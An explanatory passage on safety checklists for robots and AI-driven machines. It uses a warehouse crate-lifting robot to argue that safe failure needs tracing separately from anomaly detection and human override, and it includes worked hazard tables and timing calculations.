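The practical case for leaving safe failure out is that people are more likely to use a short checklist. If a team spends ten minutes on each question, 15 questions take two and a half hours and 60 take ten hours, by which time a tired team may be ticking boxes without thinking. This argument is plausible, though a long checklist could still be worth the time for a dangerous machine.

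Overlapping items can also lead to double counting. Suppose a company's checklist has ten safety requirements, including anomaly detection, human override and safe failure, and the company approves any project that meets eight. A single emergency-stop circuit that either a detector or a person can activate might meet all three. The project would then need to meet only five others to pass, and a manager who saw eight ticks might think it had eight separate safeguards.

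The case for listing safe failure separately is that detection and override can both work while the outcome is still dangerous. Suppose a warehouse robot lifts 20-kilogram crates with a suction gripper and carries them two metres above the floor. It has an anomaly detector and a stop button. Either one cuts all power, including power to the suction pump, so the robot drops its crate.

The crate takes about 0.6 seconds to reach the floor and lands at about 6 metres per second. Anyone who presses the button is standing beside the robot and may be close enough for the crate to hit them. The detector is most useful when someone unexpectedly walks under the crate, but that is also when dropping it is most dangerous.

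A better detector could even make this robot more dangerous. Suppose the detector raises 200 alarms a month, the robot is holding a crate in the air during 30% of them, and someone is in the crate's way in 1% of those cases. That would be 0.6 dangerous drops a month, or about seven a year. A more sensitive detector that raised twice as many alarms in similar conditions would cause about 14 a year.

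The robot would pass a checklist that covered only detection and override, even if the team answered truthfully. Adding the question "Does the robot fail safely?" might not help, because the team could answer yes and point to the stop button, which they had already counted as the override. A question about what happens to the crate when someone presses the button would be much harder to answer wrongly. ALTAI comes closer to this than a plain question about a stop button, because it refers to aborting an operation safely, though a hurried team might still overlook the word "safely".

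### Tracing each hazard

A company can keep its checklist short and still catch this mistake. Instead of adding an item for each safety concept, it can require the team to trace every serious hazard from the trigger to the safe state, with a time limit and a test. For the original robot, the trace would look like this:

| Step | Someone is under a raised crate |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The detector raises an alarm or someone presses the button |
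| Response | The robot cuts its own power |
| Safe state | None, because the crate falls |
| Time limit | Not set |
| Test | Staff pressed the button when the robot was empty |

The missing safe state is now obvious, and so is the reason that the test didn't reveal it.

Suppose the team replaces the suction gripper with jaws that springs hold shut and that need power to open. Losing power now secures the crate, just as losing pressure applies a train's air brakes. The change creates a different problem, because jaws that stay shut without power could trap someone's hand, so the robot also needs a manual release. The team traces five hazards for the new design:

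| Hazard | Trigger | Response | Safe state | Time limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walks towards a raised crate | A laser scanner finds a person within 3 metres | The wheels brake and the jaws stay shut | Robot stationary, crate secure | 1.1 seconds | Move a dummy towards the robot from every side |
| The power fails while a crate is in the air | The loss of power itself | Springs hold the jaws shut and apply the brakes | Robot stationary, crate secure until staff lower it | Immediate, and the grip must last an hour | Cut the power with the heaviest crate at full height |
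| The jaws close on a hand at a shelf | A force sensor, the stop button or the manual release | The jaws open | Hand free, crate still on the shelf | Half a second for the sensor | Use a dummy hand, with and without power |
| A fire breaks out | The building's fire alarm | The robots clear the exits and lower their crates | Robots parked in marked bays | One minute | Hold a fire drill with every robot running |
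| Something nobody listed | The anomaly detector or a worker | The robot stops, then lowers its crate if the floor is clear | Robot stationary, crate secure or on the floor | 4 seconds for an object 4 metres ahead | Use objects that nobody used to tune the detector |

The time limits come from distances and speeds. If the robot travels at 1 metre per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6, they cover the 3 metres between them in just over 1.1 seconds. A scanner that detects the person in 0.2 seconds and brakes that stop the robot in another 0.5 would meet the limit. Staff who had to notice the person and press the button would often be too late.

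The table also shows that pressing the same stop button can call for different responses. The jaws must stay shut if the crate is in the air, but open if they have closed on a hand at a shelf. A separate checkbox for human override wouldn't show this, since the robot has a stop button either way.

Comparing the rows can also reveal common-cause failures. A broken spring would defeat the protection in both of the first two rows, so the team could add a second spring or inspect the first one more often. A fire that cuts the power would leave the robots unable to clear the exits, so the team needs to trace that combination too.

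Tracing takes more work than ticking a box, and people can do it carelessly. A team might write "tested" without running the test, or choose a generous time limit to make the row look complete. The table is more reliable if each test has a date and a recorded result, and if somebody outside the team repeats the most important tests.

A team can only trace the hazards it thinks of. Amodei and colleagues describe a learning helicopter with a fixed program that takes over and gains height whenever the helicopter is too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but a system that runs a power grid can fail in more ways than anyone could list. The last row of the robot's table covers failures that nobody listed, and it most needs an anomaly detector. Because nobody knows in advance what the detector will find, the response has to be tolerable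 in almost any situation. For the robot, that means keeping hold of the crate until it can see a clear place to put it down.
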